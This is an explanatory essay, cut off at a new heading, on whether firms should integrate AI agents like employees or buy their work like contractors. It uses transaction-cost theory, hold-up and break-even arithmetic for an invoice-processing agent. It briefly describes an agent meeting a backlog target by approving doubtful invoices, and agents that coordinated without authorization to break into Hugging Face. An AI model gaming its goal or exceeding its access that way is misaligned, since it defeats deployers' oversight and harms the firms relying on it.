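# AI agents as employees or contractors: what theories of the firm predict and what it means for oversight

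## What it means for an AI agent to be an employee or a contractor

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out multi-step tasks using software tools, with little direction along the way. A company can build an agent into its own staff, systems and chain of command, or it can buy the agent's work from an outside supplier. Economists call this the make-or-buy question and have long studied it for human labor and physical parts. With AI agents, the choice affects cost and also determines who can monitor the agent and who has to answer for harm.

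No AI agent is legally an employee. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that courts and trading partners rely on registered identities for people and firms, and that AI agents have no equivalent. One option they consider is legal personhood, which would let an agent sue and be sued. The agent would then need its own assets for a court to seize. For now, a person or company has to be legally responsible for every agent, and the terms "employee" and "contractor" are useful only for describing how an organization governs the work, including who gives the instructions, what the agent can access, and what the organization pays for.

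### What an agent consists of

There is no agreed definition of an agent, but the working ones overlap. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 prominent products, set four conditions. A product had to work with little human oversight, pursue a broad goal, be able to change things outside the conversation, and handle vague instructions across a range of related tasks. In practice, pursuing a broad goal meant making at least three tool calls on its own without step-by-step instructions. *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, distinguishes AI agents from "agentic AI", meaning several coordinated agents that divide up a goal and work on it over long periods. A company can make or buy either, so the make-or-buy question is the same for both.

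Suppose a pump manufacturer with 400 employees uses an agent to handle the roughly 3,000 supplier invoices it receives each month. The agent compares each invoice with the purchase order and the warehouse's delivery record, writes to the supplier about any mismatch, enters the invoice in the accounts and queues it for payment. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists the components of such a system. A language model does the reasoning and plans the steps. Plain-language instructions set the agent's role and limits, for example that it must query any price more than two percent above the order. Memory stores information from earlier work, such as the fact that one steel supplier always bills freight separately. Tools connect the agent to the company's email, accounting system and payment queue.

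IMDA also distinguishes the range of actions an agent can take from its autonomy, meaning how far it decides for itself when and how to act. The two can vary independently. The invoice agent might be able to change suppliers' bank details but need a clerk's approval each time, or it might go through all the invoices unsupervised but only be able to read and flag them.

### Following directions and selling results

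In economics the distinction between employee and contractor goes back to Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*. A workman who moves from one department to another, Coase observed, goes because someone orders it and not because relative prices have changed. The contract behind this is an unusual one. In return for pay, the worker agrees to obey an employer's directions "within certain limits", and the contract need only fix those limits. A contractor sells a result instead. Coase took the test from a legal textbook of the time: an employer may tell an employee what to do, when and how, whereas contractors manage their own work so as to deliver what they promised. He added that no hard line divides the cases, because there can be more or less direction. (The larger part of his argument concerns when each of them costs less.)

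The pump manufacturer's accounts clerk is an employee under this test. If the finance director wants overdue invoices done first this week, the clerk does them first. An outside bookkeeping firm is a contractor because it owes the manufacturer a correct set of books by the end of the month but decides who does the work and in what order.

Besides who directs the work, employees and contractors may also differ in that an employee has promised to be available at an agreed wage. *Employee or Contractor?* (Raith, 2023) builds on Herbert Simon's 1951 model of employment as authority in exchange for a wage. In its example, a client needs an IT specialist to work on a database rather than a website. An employed specialist and an independent one will both work on the database, but the independent one can decline the job or ask for a surcharge. In Raith's model, only the threat of dismissal enforces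 the employee's promise, so the wage has to be high enough to make the job worth keeping.

This mechanism mostly doesn't apply to an AI agent, which has no wage to lose and isn't threatened by dismissal in the sense Raith's model requires. Models refuse some requests because of how developers trained them, not because the price was too low. The vendor, the company that supplies the agent or the model it runs on, is the one that can decline or charge more. So the deployer, the organization that uses the agent in its own work, may direct every step the agent takes and still depend on a vendor that can raise its prices or withdraw the model. Staufer and colleagues list price changes, outages and safety regressions among the risks of the industry's reliance on a few models. A company that "employs" an agent may therefore get control over the work without the promised supply of it that comes with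 human employment.

An integrated agent is at one end of the range. Like an employee, it takes day-to-day direction from the deployer and has standing access to the deployer's systems. With a contracted agent, at the other end, the deployer buys results and the vendor decides how to do the work.

### Why agreements leave gaps

Most of the theory relevant to these agents rests on a few ideas about ordinary dealings between people. One is transaction costs, which are the costs of finding a supplier, agreeing terms, checking the work and settling disputes. Besides paying the roofer, a homeowner with a leaking roof has to make phone calls, compare quotes, and perhaps argue about a stain that reappears in spring. The cost of checking that work is correct and acceptable is called verification cost. For the roof, it includes waiting for heavy rain.

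An incomplete contract is an agreement that does not cover every situation that may arise. Oliver Hart shared the 2016 economics prize for work on such contracts. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2016) explains his main idea that when the parties cannot specify what to do, they must specify who has the right to decide. This right is called residual control. For example, if a tenant wants to cut down an apple tree and the lease has no clause about trees, the landlord decides. Whoever holds the right also has a stronger position in later bargaining, and so has more reason to invest in the relationship.

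Investment matters because some of it, which economists call relationship-specific investment, loses much of its value if the two parties separate. Suppose a baker buys an unusual oven to make one hotel's bread. The hotel can then insist on a lower price, knowing that the oven is little use for anyone else's loaves. Hold-up means demanding better terms after the other side has made an investment it cannot take elsewhere. The pump manufacturer runs the same risk if its staff spend six months teaching a vendor's agent the habits of 200 suppliers.

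The principal-agent problem arises when one party, the principal, hands work to another, the agent, whose interests differ and whose effort the principal cannot fully see. (Economists use "agent" here for anyone who acts for someone else.) For example, a driver whose garage recommends new brake pads usually can't tell whether the old ones were worn. *Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) describes a close parallel in which a user asks an AI service to summarize sensitive medical records, and the service passes the job to a cheaper model than the user would want, without the user seeing which model wrote the summary.

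With AI, trouble in that relationship can come from two sources. The vendor may have an interest in saving money, and the AI agent may pursue something other than what those it works for intend, which is called misalignment. Hadfield and Koh trace misalignment to the same gap that makes contracts incomplete. Developers train models by rewarding some outputs over others, but they can't specify the right reward for every situation, just as a lawyer can't write a clause for every event. As a result, Hadfield and Koh write, "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". For example, if the manufacturer tells its invoice agent to reduce the backlog, the agent might do so by approving doubtful invoices, even if nobody at the vendor wanted anything improper.

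Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen propose modeling AI agents as money maximizers, while granting that this partly conflates agents with their providers and that agents' response to incentives depends on training. Their main evidence is a drop in the performance of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on complex engineering tasks. Its creator attributed the drop to two design changes that let the model choose how long to think and put its default effort level in the middle of the range. That looks more like a vendor's decision about cost than an agent's response to payment. It seems safer to assume that a payment scheme influences the vendor, and affects the agent only through the changes the vendor then makes to it.

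### Features of employment that come apart

Hiring a person settles many things at once. The employee does the thinking and gains the experience, while the employer directs the work and provides a badge and a login. Pay is usually based on time worked. If the employee injures a stranger on the job, the employer may bear vicarious liability, which is legal responsibility for harm done by someone else. Even for a person, employment status depends on several facts. In *Topic no. 762, Independent contractor vs. employee*, the US Internal Revenue Service groups the evidence under behavioral control, financial control and the relationship of the parties, and considers all of it together.

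For an AI agent at least five features can go to different parties or take different forms.

The first is who runs the model. Staufer and colleagues found that, at the end of 2025, almost all of the 30 agents they studied relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, and only leading AI developers and Chinese companies ran their own models. A business that buys an agent from a software vendor therefore often relies indirectly on a model company it has no contract with.

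Who directs the work is a separate question. HubSpot's Breeze, one of the products in the index, lets business customers fill in templates for the agent's instructions and choose which actions need approval. HubSpot runs the platform, and OpenAI supplies the underlying models. Staufer and colleagues describe the resulting agent as a joint product of the platform and the business user, neither of which fully controls the other's contribution or can see into it.

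An AI agent's memory and access differ from a human worker's in ways that matter a good deal for ownership. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) notes that human knowledge is largely tacit and is reduced to an incomplete summary when one person hands work to another, while copies of a model share the same trained parameters and can pass on their complete working state. Handoffs between agents still go wrong in practice. The paper cites tests in which teams of agents failed on 41 to 87 percent of tasks, and lost context was one of the causes. A clerk who resigns takes away years of knowledge about suppliers, whereas an agent's stored knowledge of them is a set of files that stays with whichever company keeps the files. A company can also adjust an agent's access. IMDA recommends that each agent have its own identity, which may need to be linked to a supervising person or department,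 and that no user be able to grant an agent more permissions than the user has.

A firm can pay for an AI agent by the amount of computing it uses, usually counted in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. It can also pay a subscription or pay for results. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen cite guidance from Amazon that suggests paying a recruitment agent one sum for each candidate successfully screened and another for each hire.

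The last feature is who is accountable for the result. IMDA says organizations that deploy agents remain accountable for what the agents do, and it advises them to specify in their contracts which duties fall on outside suppliers. This guidance does not by itself decide a lawsuit. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a later version distinguishes the responsibilities of platform providers, system providers and app developers. It also lists the use of third-party agents as a factor in how likely a risk is to occur.

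### Five arrangements

Five combinations of these features cover most of the range. The pump manufacturer could use any of them for its invoices.

1. *Self-run open model.* An open-weight model is one that anyone can download in full and modify. The manufacturer's IT staff install such a model on computers the company controls, write the software around it and set the rules.
2. *Rented model.* The manufacturer's staff still write the software and the rules, but at each step the software sends a request to a model on a vendor's computers.
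3. *Packaged agent.* A vendor sells a finished invoice agent that logs in to the manufacturer's accounting system. The accounts department adjusts its settings and approval limits.
4. *Outcome service.* The manufacturer forwards its invoices to an outside company and pays for each one processed correctly. The company chooses the model, the steps and whether any people help.
5. *Marketplace agent.* To clear a backlog of 900 disputed invoices, the manufacturer picks an agent from an online marketplace, hands over the files and pays for that task. The relationship then ends.

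| Arrangement | Who runs the model | Who directs the work | Access and memory | What the deployer pays for | Who answers for a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Self-run open model | Deployer | Deployer | Standing access; deployer keeps the memory | Its own computers and staff | Deployer |
| 2. Rented model | Vendor | Deployer | Standing access through the deployer's software; deployer keeps the memory | Tokens | Deployer, apart from the vendor's promises about the service |
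| 3. Packaged agent | Vendor, often with another company's model | Vendor designs the process; deployer configures and approves | Standing access; vendor often keeps the memory | Subscription or usage, sometimes results | Both, as their contract divides it |
| 4. Outcome service | Vendor or its supplier | Vendor | Documents the deployer sends; vendor keeps the memory | Accepted results | Vendor to the deployer; deployer to its own suppliers |
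| 5. Marketplace agent | Seller or its supplier | Seller, within the task description | Files for one task; deployer keeps only the output | The task | Seller, as far as the marketplace's terms go; otherwise deployer |

The entries give the typical case, and a contract can change most of them. The self-run and rented models are integrated agents, while the outcome service and the marketplace agent are contracted ones. The packaged agent falls between the two groups. It is probably most like an agency temp, who works at the client's desk on the client's instructions while another firm recruits the temp and bills the client.

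Oliver Williamson distinguished markets, hierarchies (internal organization under administrative control) and hybrids that mix the two. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026) classifies an arrangement as a hybrid whenever a firm controls some elements of an activity and buys others on the market, and it includes AI-assisted software development in that category. On that definition, the rented model is also a hybrid, since the manufacturer directs everything except the model. Only the self-run open model comes close to in-house production, and even then another organization trained the model and the manufacturer has to accept the result.

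The features can also combine in ways that are uncommon among people. If the vendor of the packaged agent replaces its subscription with a fee for each invoice cleared, the manufacturer will have an agent with an insider's standing login, from a supplier that earns money only when invoices clear. Few companies would knowingly give a human contractor on piece rates permanent access to the payment queue. Here, a change in the vendor's pricing could create that arrangement without anyone in the accounts department deciding on it.

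## The cost of using the market and the cost of organizing inside

Economists of the 1930s mostly described an economy in which prices decided who made what. Coase asked why anyone would then set up a company and give orders inside it. He answered that using the market costs something. A buyer has to find out the relevant prices and negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. Specialists who sell price information make the search cheaper but don't eliminate it. A long contract saves on repeated bargaining, but the further ahead it runs, the less able the buyer is to specify what the supplier should do. An employment contract avoids much of this because it leaves the details to the employer.

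That explains why firms exist, but not why there is more than one. Coase's explanation was that organizing has costs too, and they rise as a firm takes on more. Each additional transaction may be harder to manage than the last, and managers begin to put people and equipment to the wrong uses. Both problems get worse when the work is spread over many places, when the tasks differ a lot, and when prices change often. A firm therefore grows until organizing one more transaction inside costs as much as buying it on the market or leaving it to another firm. A company makes this decision one task at a time, so the pump manufacturer can sensibly make its own impellers, buy its payroll service and be undecided about invoices.

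Coase expected the telephone and the telegraph to make firms larger, because they made it cheaper to manage work at a distance. But he added in a footnote that most inventions change both the cost of organizing work inside a firm and the cost of using the market. If the telephone lowered the cost of using the market more than the cost of organizing, firms would shrink. The same uncertainty applies to AI agents. An agent that can find and vet an outside bookkeeping service can probably also do some of the bookkeeping, so companies may not buy more even if agents make buying cheaper.

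### A break-even for invoices

Suppose an outside company charges the pump manufacturer $0.60 to process an invoice, and the manufacturer spends another $0.30 checking each result. Running its own agent would cost the manufacturer $0.45 per invoice for computing and checks, plus $6,000 a month for the people who maintain the agent and deal with its failures. That saves $0.45 per invoice, so the manufacturer would need about 13,333 invoices a month (6,000 ÷ 0.45) to recover the fixed cost. With only 3,000 invoices a month, outsourcing would cost $2,700 and running its own agent would cost $7,350, so the manufacturer should outsource.

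*AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) applies the same rule to companies' legal work. A company brings a category of work inside when its volume reaches F ÷ (p − c), where F is the fixed cost of maintaining the capability, p is the outside cost per unit and c is the inside cost per unit. The table shows how the break-even volume for invoices changes with these costs.

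| Change | Outside cost per invoice | Inside cost per invoice | Inside fixed cost per month | Break-even, invoices per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.90 | $0.45 | $6,000 | 13,333 |
| Outside checking falls to $0.15 | $0.75 | $0.45 | $6,000 | 20,000 |
| Outside checking rises to $0.60 | $1.20 | $0.45 | $6,000 | 8,000 |
| Inside fixed cost halves | $0.90 | $0.45 | $3,000 | 6,667 |
| Every cost halves | $0.45 | $0.225 | $3,000 | 13,333 |

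The last row illustrates Coase's footnote with numbers. If AI cuts every cost by the same proportion, companies save a lot of money but the boundary of the firm doesn't move. Zhang and colleagues likewise conclude that AI's net effect on the boundary is ambiguous, since it can lower both a client's own costs and its suppliers' prices.

The pump manufacturer is so far below the break-even that none of these changes would alter its choice. Its fixed cost would have to fall to $1,350 a month, or the cost of outside checking rise to $1.85 per invoice. For small deployers, then, the fixed cost probably matters most. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on coding agents and the software business, explains that this cost has favored vendors because they can spread development over many customers, while a company building for itself cannot. Coding agents now make a working alternative much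 cheaper to write. But the paper also notes that open-source software, which is free to obtain, still needs someone to choose, adapt, verify and maintain it. Most of the $6,000 in the example pays for that kind of work. If agents take over this work too, much smaller companies could make rather than buy.

### Cheaper search, bargaining and monitoring

The usual argument that AI will favor buying starts from the fact that transaction costs are largely the cost of people's time. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) points out that AI agents could learn prices, negotiate terms, write contracts and monitor compliance at very low marginal cost. If agents do these tasks well, the paper argues, make-or-buy boundaries may shift significantly. An agent can request and compare many quotes at once, book one and follow up on the work. It can also bargain for longer than a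 person would, because the only added expense of a longer negotiation is computing. In one of the paper's examples, an agent starts negotiating in January 2026 for a rental in the summer of 2027.

In the invoice example, the manufacturer's agent might send the same 50 old invoices to 40 bookkeeping services and compare the results, which no clerk would have time to do. It could then check the chosen service's work against the purchase orders every night. If this cut the cost of outside checking to $0.15, the break-even point would rise to 20,000 invoices a month, and companies with between 13,333 and 20,000 would switch from making to buying.

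Cheaper coordination could also lead customers to buy AI in parts instead of as a finished product. According to *Going Headless?* (2026), customers who need AI for accounting or law have always been able to build it, buy a finished product or assemble parts from several providers. Assembling usually cost more than the premium on the finished product, because someone had to connect the parts, reconcile their data formats and handle the errors. If agents can do this cheaply, customers will pay a premium only for the parts that remain hard to assemble. Deployers would still buy on the market, but from several suppliers instead of one.

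Shahidi and colleagues are fairly cautious about how much easier agents will make it to use the market. When sending a message takes almost no effort, people send too many. Employers already report several times more job applications than a few years ago, and a buyer inviting bids could be flooded in the same way. One person can also run many fake identities. They note that price differences between sellers largely persisted after the internet arrived, partly because sellers found new ways to make their prices hard to compare. Many economists had expected those differences to disappear. A platform that lends its users an agent may have it steer them toward the platform's preferred options, so a buyer who relies on a marketplace's own agent saves time but may not find the best supplier. The paper deliberately sets aside how AI changes the cost of producing goods and services, and so omits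 much of what determines whether a company makes or buys.

### What happens as suppliers multiply

Buying from many small suppliers adds the cost of making their work fit together. Klein and Wieczorek (2026), in *The Headless Firm*, model this cost and argue that AI agents change how fast it grows. Both are founders of Mantix, which builds infrastructure for this kind of arrangement, so they have a commercial interest in the conclusion.

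Klein and Wieczorek model total coordination cost as the sum of verification, integration and governance costs. Integration means building and maintaining the connections between suppliers' systems, and governance includes audits and permissions. They assume that governance costs the same per task however the suppliers connect, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

The saving comes from integration. If each supplier's system needs its own connection to every other, n suppliers need n(n − 1)/2 connections, which grows roughly with n². Twenty suppliers make 190 pairs, and adding another means building 20 new connections. With a shared protocol, a common standard that every system follows, each supplier connects once. Twenty suppliers then need 20 links, and the next one needs a single link more. (The comparison flatters the protocol somewhat. A manufacturer whose 20 suppliers never exchange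 anything with each other needs only 20 links to begin with.)

Software companies tried something like this before, by splitting large systems into separate services. The services often used the same name for data fields with different meanings, and the rigid software that translated between them broke whenever either service changed. Klein and Wieczorek expect language models to do better because they can interpret what a field means and rewrite a connection when it breaks.

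Once connections are cheap, everything depends on verification. In the model, checking one task costs

b·k^γ + d·q·k²

where k is the number of suppliers involved in the task and q is the share of them whose results have to be consistent with each other. The constants b and d set the price of the two kinds of check. The b term covers checks on each supplier's work separately, such as whether the lines of an invoice add up to its total. Companies can reuse these tests from one task to the next, so the cost may grow more slowly than the number of suppliers, which in the formula means that γ is below one. If γ is 0.5, going from four suppliers to eight raises this cost by about 41 percent. The d term covers checks between suppliers, for example whether the service that matches invoices and the service that pays them agree on which ones are settled. Going from four suppliers to eight quadruples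 it.

Klein and Wieczorek's condition for their arrangement to be stable is that the cost of verifying a task grows more slowly than the number of suppliers in it. When suppliers' results depend heavily on each other, the condition fails, checking costs rise with the square of the number of suppliers, and the work moves back under one organization. They describe this failure as q growing in proportion to the number of suppliers in the market. Because q is a share, it can't exceed one, so it can't grow this way for long. But the formula implies that the condition fails sooner than they suggest, because at any fixed q above zero, checks between suppliers eventually outgrow everything else as tasks involve more suppliers.

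Klein and Wieczorek expect the model's case for buying to hold where agents mostly read records or make changes that someone can undo, and to fail for core ledgers, payment settlement and safety-critical control. Invoice processing includes both kinds of work. The manufacturer might buy the reading and matching from several competing services and keep one agent of its own to enter invoices in the accounts and pay them. A company also needs a usable record of how its work is done before agents can divide it up, and Klein and Wieczorek concede that most companies don't have one, because the exceptions exist only in people's memories and habits.

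There is little evidence for the model so far. The paper reports that connecting a new tool through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking models to tools and data, often takes about the same small effort each time. It calls such observations early signals and leaves a proper test for later. The model also compares ways of coordinating outside suppliers but has no term for the cost of doing the work inside the firm, which the paper acknowledges AI can lower too, by automating monitoring, reporting and the routing of information. The paper adds that outside specialists would still win because knowledge in fields like medicine, law and software goes out of date faster and faster, and a specialist can spread the cost of keeping up over many clients. That argument is weaker for invoices, because accounts payable changes slowly by comparison.

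### Outsiders who are costly to trust

AI might also make buying more expensive. The economics blogger Noah Smith argues this in Noahpinion's *Will AI make companies outsource more, or less?*, using payroll as an example. In 1937, a factory that wanted an outside firm to run its payroll had to search the phone book, ask around about reputations and have someone visit to collect the hours. Walking down the hall to its own payroll office was far easier. By 2007, the internet had made the outside firm easy to find and monitor, and many people assume that AI will continue the trend.

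Smith objects that AI creates information as well as analyzing it. It can invent a payroll company, build its website and make up customers who vouch for it, and the company can disappear with the money. He cites a BBC report on foreign sellers who used AI-generated pictures and life stories to pass as family-run British shops. A buyer can have its own AI investigate, but this might take a top model and a lot of tokens, and that expense is also a transaction cost.

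A second worry applies even if agents are honest. People change little from month to month, so dealing with a contractor once tells you something about the next time. Smith doubts that AI agents have shown they can keep the same goals, character and abilities over a business relationship lasting months or years. If they can't, buyers have to establish trust repeatedly, as Bitcoin does at great expense with every transaction. He concludes that companies able to establish trust internally could become very large, while solo businesses do well in work where long-term trust between agents matters little.

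Smith's argument could apply to the invoice example in two ways. If the manufacturer has to check each outside result more thoroughly, at $0.60 instead of $0.30, the break-even falls to 8,000. If checking stays at $0.30 per invoice but repeatedly vetting the vendor costs $1,500 a month, the outside option has a fixed cost too, and the break-even falls to 10,000.

The argument about fakery seems sound, but buyers can stick to vendors they already know instead of making the product themselves. That would favor established suppliers over new ones, and the work would remain outside the company. The argument about consistency also applies to agents a company builds itself. If the agent runs on a rented model, it is still subject to the vendor's changes to that model, as users of Claude Code found when its default effort level changed. Only a company that runs its own copy of a model can keep it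 fixed. Inconsistency is therefore a reason to control the version of the model, which a company could also demand in a contract, and only indirectly a reason to bring work inside.

### Limits on the size of a firm

The other half of Coase's comparison is the cost of organizing work inside the firm. Hadfield and Koh suggest that firms may be kept from growing ever larger by human limits that AI agents don't share. People can communicate only so fast, and most dislike work enough to need monitoring. AI agents can exchange information almost instantly, and developers can, at least in principle, design them not to shirk.

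Hadfield and Koh give separate reasons why firms using agents might grow in scale, by doing more of the same thing, and in scope, by moving into new lines of business. Scale might grow because agents generate data as they work that can improve them, and the company can copy each improvement to all its agents at once. A skilled clerk, by contrast, can train only a few others, and the training takes months. Scope might grow because an agent trained in one field may also be good at another, and because cheaper coordination would let one company maintain many different capabilities. Hadfield and Koh cite a model by Chen, Elliott and Koh in which falling coordination costs cause a sudden shift from many specialized firms to a few large ones active in many industries.

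It isn't obvious which company would grow, though. If the agent belongs to a vendor with 500 customers, the vendor may collect the data and spread the improvements among them, and these economies of scale would give customers a reason to buy. Who owns what an agent learns depends on contracts and bargaining power as well as cost.

Imas and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, give the limit on firm size a mathematical form. They separate competence, meaning how well an agent does its tasks, from coordination, meaning how well agents work together as their number grows. In their introductory example, a firm with m members, human or AI, produces this much per member:

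L × e^(φm/(1+m)) × (1+m)^(y−1)

L is the firm's competence. The middle factor is the gain from dividing up the work, which rises quickly at first and then levels off, with φ setting its strength. The last factor is the net effect of having more colleagues. Each member builds on the others' work but also has to divide attention among them, and while the coordination score y is below one, the loss is larger than the gain. The best size is where the two effects balance. Taking logarithms and setting the slope to zero gives φ/(1+m)² = (1−y)/(1+m), and therefore

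best size = φ/(1 − y) − 1.

Imas and colleagues set φ at 1.75. With y at 0.75, the score they give human specialists, the best firm size is 6. In their example, six coders produce 3.6 units each alone and 5.0 each as a firm. Twelve coders in one firm would produce only 4.8 each, so they do better as two firms of six. The best size rises to 16.5 when y is 0.9 and to about 57 when y is 0.97. At y = 1 there is no finite best size, because output per member keeps rising toward a ceiling as the firm grows. If y is above 1, output per member rises without limit. In either case, nothing inside the firm limits its growth, although demand still can. The model therefore produces one giant firm only in a market where buyers will absorb any quantity, and smaller firms survive in niche markets.

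The formula for the best size does not include competence. In the model, teams made up only of AI agents have a best size of about seven copies, whether the agents are as capable as an average person or better than every human at every task. A more accurate invoice agent would lower the manufacturer's costs without giving it a reason to take on more departments. By this reasoning, most of the progress that benchmarks measure is little help in predicting firm size, because the benchmarks test one agent at a time.

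Imas and colleagues judge that today's agents are still fairly poor at coordinating. They cite experiments in which adding agents lowered performance on step-by-step planning by 39 to 70 percent, and others in which uncoordinated groups multiplied an early error up to 17 times. They also cite OpenAI's Noam Brown, who attributes less than a tenth of recent frontier breakthroughs to agents working together. Better coordination does not necessarily serve the firm, since the agents that broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026 had coordinated without authorization. *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (2026) proposes a way to count the costs of coordination. Each time one agent passes work to another, the handoff uses tokens, causes delay, loses detail in summaries, gradually changes what terms mean, and requires verification and governance. Using more agents is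 worthwhile only when the gains from specialization and parallel work exceed these costs, which resemble those of dealing with an outside supplier but occur within one company.

The model has a large gap as a guide to the make-or-buy choice because it shows what happens when coordination inside a firm improves but leaves out changes in the difficulty of dealing with other firms. Imas and colleagues contrast it with the "Coasean Singularity" literature for this reason. They also call the formula a little ad hoc and say that their scenarios are not forecasts. Some of what would raise y inside a firm would also help between firms. If copies of one model coordinate easily, a vendor and a customer that both use it would also benefit. But a single firm can more easily provide a common goal and unrestricted sharing of files and work in progress, both of which a supplier has reasons to withhold.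 The advantage of organizing inside would then depend more on how much confidential information the agents must share to do the work than on how clever they are.

### Evidence from broadband and legal work

The spread of broadband in France offers a partial test. From 1999, France introduced broadband over ordinary phone lines, reaching some towns years before others. In *Technological Change and Domestic Outsourcing*, Bergeaud, Malgouyres and colleagues (2025) compared firms in connected places with firms still waiting. Connected firms spent more on outsourcing and employed a narrower range of occupations. In *Technological change and outsourcing*, a summary for the Banque de France, Bergeaud and Mazet-Sonilhac (2022) estimated that outsourcing spending rose by about 4 percent four years after connection. Among workers in jobs that firms can outsource, the share employed by specialized service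 companies rose by about 1.5 percentage points for skilled jobs such as IT and accounting, and by almost 4 points for low-skilled ones such as cleaning and security.

The design is fairly convincing, because the date of connection seems to have depended on fixed features of a town and not on how its economy was doing. However, the comparison relies on where broadband was available, because the researchers didn't observe which firms used it. Taken at face value, the result supports Shahidi and colleagues, because a technology that made communication easier both inside firms and between them led firms to buy more from outside suppliers.

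Besides cheaper communication, Bergeaud and Mazet-Sonilhac offer wages as an explanation. Broadband made firms more productive, and firms tend to share higher income with their own employees but not with a contractor's. Outsourcing the cleaners avoids sharing it with them. Bergeaud and Mazet-Sonilhac expected cheaper communication to matter more for work like accounting than for cleaning, yet the measured effect was larger for low-skilled jobs, which suggests that wages explain a good part of it. An AI agent earns no wage and claims no share of the firm's income, so replacing an employee with an agent removes that motive for outsourcing. The 4 percent figure is therefore probably a poor guide to how far AI agents will move the boundary, even if the direction is the same.

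In their 2021 working paper, Bergeaud, Mazet-Sonilhac and colleagues define a firm's core occupations as those for which outside workers are a poor substitute for its own, usually because the work is hard to write down. Cheaper outsourcing gives a firm little reason to outsource that work, but a strong reason to outsource the rest. For example, a firm can easily write down how to match routine invoices, but not how to decide which supplier to pay early in a bad month. An agent with years of correspondence in its memory might learn to make that decision.

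AI can do some of people's work, whereas broadband only carried messages between them. Zhang and colleagues have early evidence of AI's effect on American legal services. If AI mainly lowered the cost of working inside, companies should have hired more lawyers of their own and sent less work to law firms. The share of privately employed lawyers who work outside the legal industry was 28.7 percent in 2019 and 29.0 percent in 2024, with no clear acceleration after 2022. Industries that adopted more AI did not hire more in-house lawyers either. These figures could miss some of the change because lawyers already on staff may be handling more work with AI's help. The data also end before most legal departments could have used capable agents. Zhang and colleagues work for micro1, which produces tests of legal AI, but the employment and court figures don't depend on those tests.

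Individuals behaved differently, going without a lawyer more often. In US federal civil cases not brought by prisoners, the share with at least one party who had no lawyer stayed between 9.5 and 12.1 percent for nearly two decades, then reached 16.8 percent in fiscal 2025. The share rose 6.6 percentage points relative to prisoners' petitions in the same districts, or 5.7 after allowing for an earlier trend. The contrast fits the break-even rule reasonably well. Someone with a single lawsuit mainly has to draft the documents, which AI makes much easier, while a company taking on a whole category of legal work has to maintain the knowledge, supervision and coordination year after year.

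Companies did move work, but between outside suppliers. In 2025 the largest law firms' revenue grew by 13 percent on almost flat hours, while demand grew faster at cheaper firms. Much of this shift began before generative AI, so it is hard to say how much AI caused. Still, it suggests that when AI makes a lower-priced supplier good enough for routine work, a client can get most of the savings by switching suppliers, without taking on the fixed cost of doing the work itself. A simple choice between making and buying leaves out this option.

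## Lock-in and the value of owning what the agent learns

Switching to a cheaper supplier saves money only if the buyer loses little in the move. The pump manufacturer could replace an outside invoice service within weeks if the new one needed only the invoices. It would take longer if the old service had spent a year learning which suppliers bill freight separately and which ones always send a credit note in December. The break-even rule leaves out this loss because it treats each month's costs as independent of who did the work the month before.

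Williamson (1979), in *Transaction-Cost Economics*, made such losses central to the make-or-buy question. He described transactions by their uncertainty, their frequency, and how much relationship-specific investment they require, which economists call asset specificity. He thought asset specificity was probably the most important of the three. A buyer of standard goods can go to another seller, so competition keeps protecting it. When the work requires specific investment, many suppliers may bid at the start, but the winner then trains its people on the buyer's work, and soon neither side can replace the other cheaply.

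Uncertainty causes most of its harm in that situation. Because contracts are incomplete, the parties bargain over who gains from each adjustment to new circumstances, and some worthwhile adjustments never happen. Frequency matters because special arrangements, such as an in-house department, cost money to set up, and only recurring work pays for them. Processing 3,000 invoices a month might justify a department, but clearing a single backlog of 900 would not. Frequent dealing can also make it safer to buy from another firm. Peter Klein (2006), in *The Treatment of Frequency in Transaction Cost Economics*, points out that firms that trade with each other repeatedly have a reputation for fairness to protect, which can substitute for bringing the work inside.

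Williamson counted skills and shared language, as well as machinery, as specific investments. He quotes the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who watched a Hungarian factory fail for a year to make one flawless light bulb on an imported machine, while an identical machine worked well in Germany. An agent's knowledge of one company's suppliers is also a specific investment.

### How hold-up works

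*Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) explains hold-up with a printing press. A printer installs a press for a newspaper publisher who agrees to pay $5,500 a day. Running the press costs $1,500 a day and the investment costs another $4,000 a day, so the printer breaks even. Once the press is in place, the next-best customer would pay only $3,500 a day. The publisher can claim that business is bad and cut its payment to just above $3,500, taking nearly $2,000 a day from the printer, who will still do better to accept than to switch customers.

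The printer can do the same to the publisher by reporting a "breakdown" when an edition is due. Klein and colleagues suggest this is why newspapers generally own their presses, while book publishers, who can wait for another printer, generally don't.

An agent's vendor could have similar leverage. Suppose the manufacturer expects to need an agent for two more years and would have to spend $12,000 in staff time to teach a rival's agent what the current one knows. If rivals charge what the vendor charges now, the vendor can raise its price by almost $500 a month before the manufacturer would save money by switching.

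A higher price only moves money from one company to another. The larger loss comes earlier, when a company that expects hold-up invests less to avoid becoming dependent. A manufacturer worried about its vendor's next price rise might take less care correcting the agent, which would then perform worse for as long as the manufacturer used it.

Klein and colleagues expected companies to respond by owning specialized assets, because they assumed that contracting costs rise faster than ownership costs as assets become more specialized. They also discussed long-term contracts and the threat of losing future business. A vendor with 500 customers has a lot of future business to lose, but the threat works only if customers can tell an opportunistic price rise from one caused by higher computing costs.

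### What becomes specific to one agent

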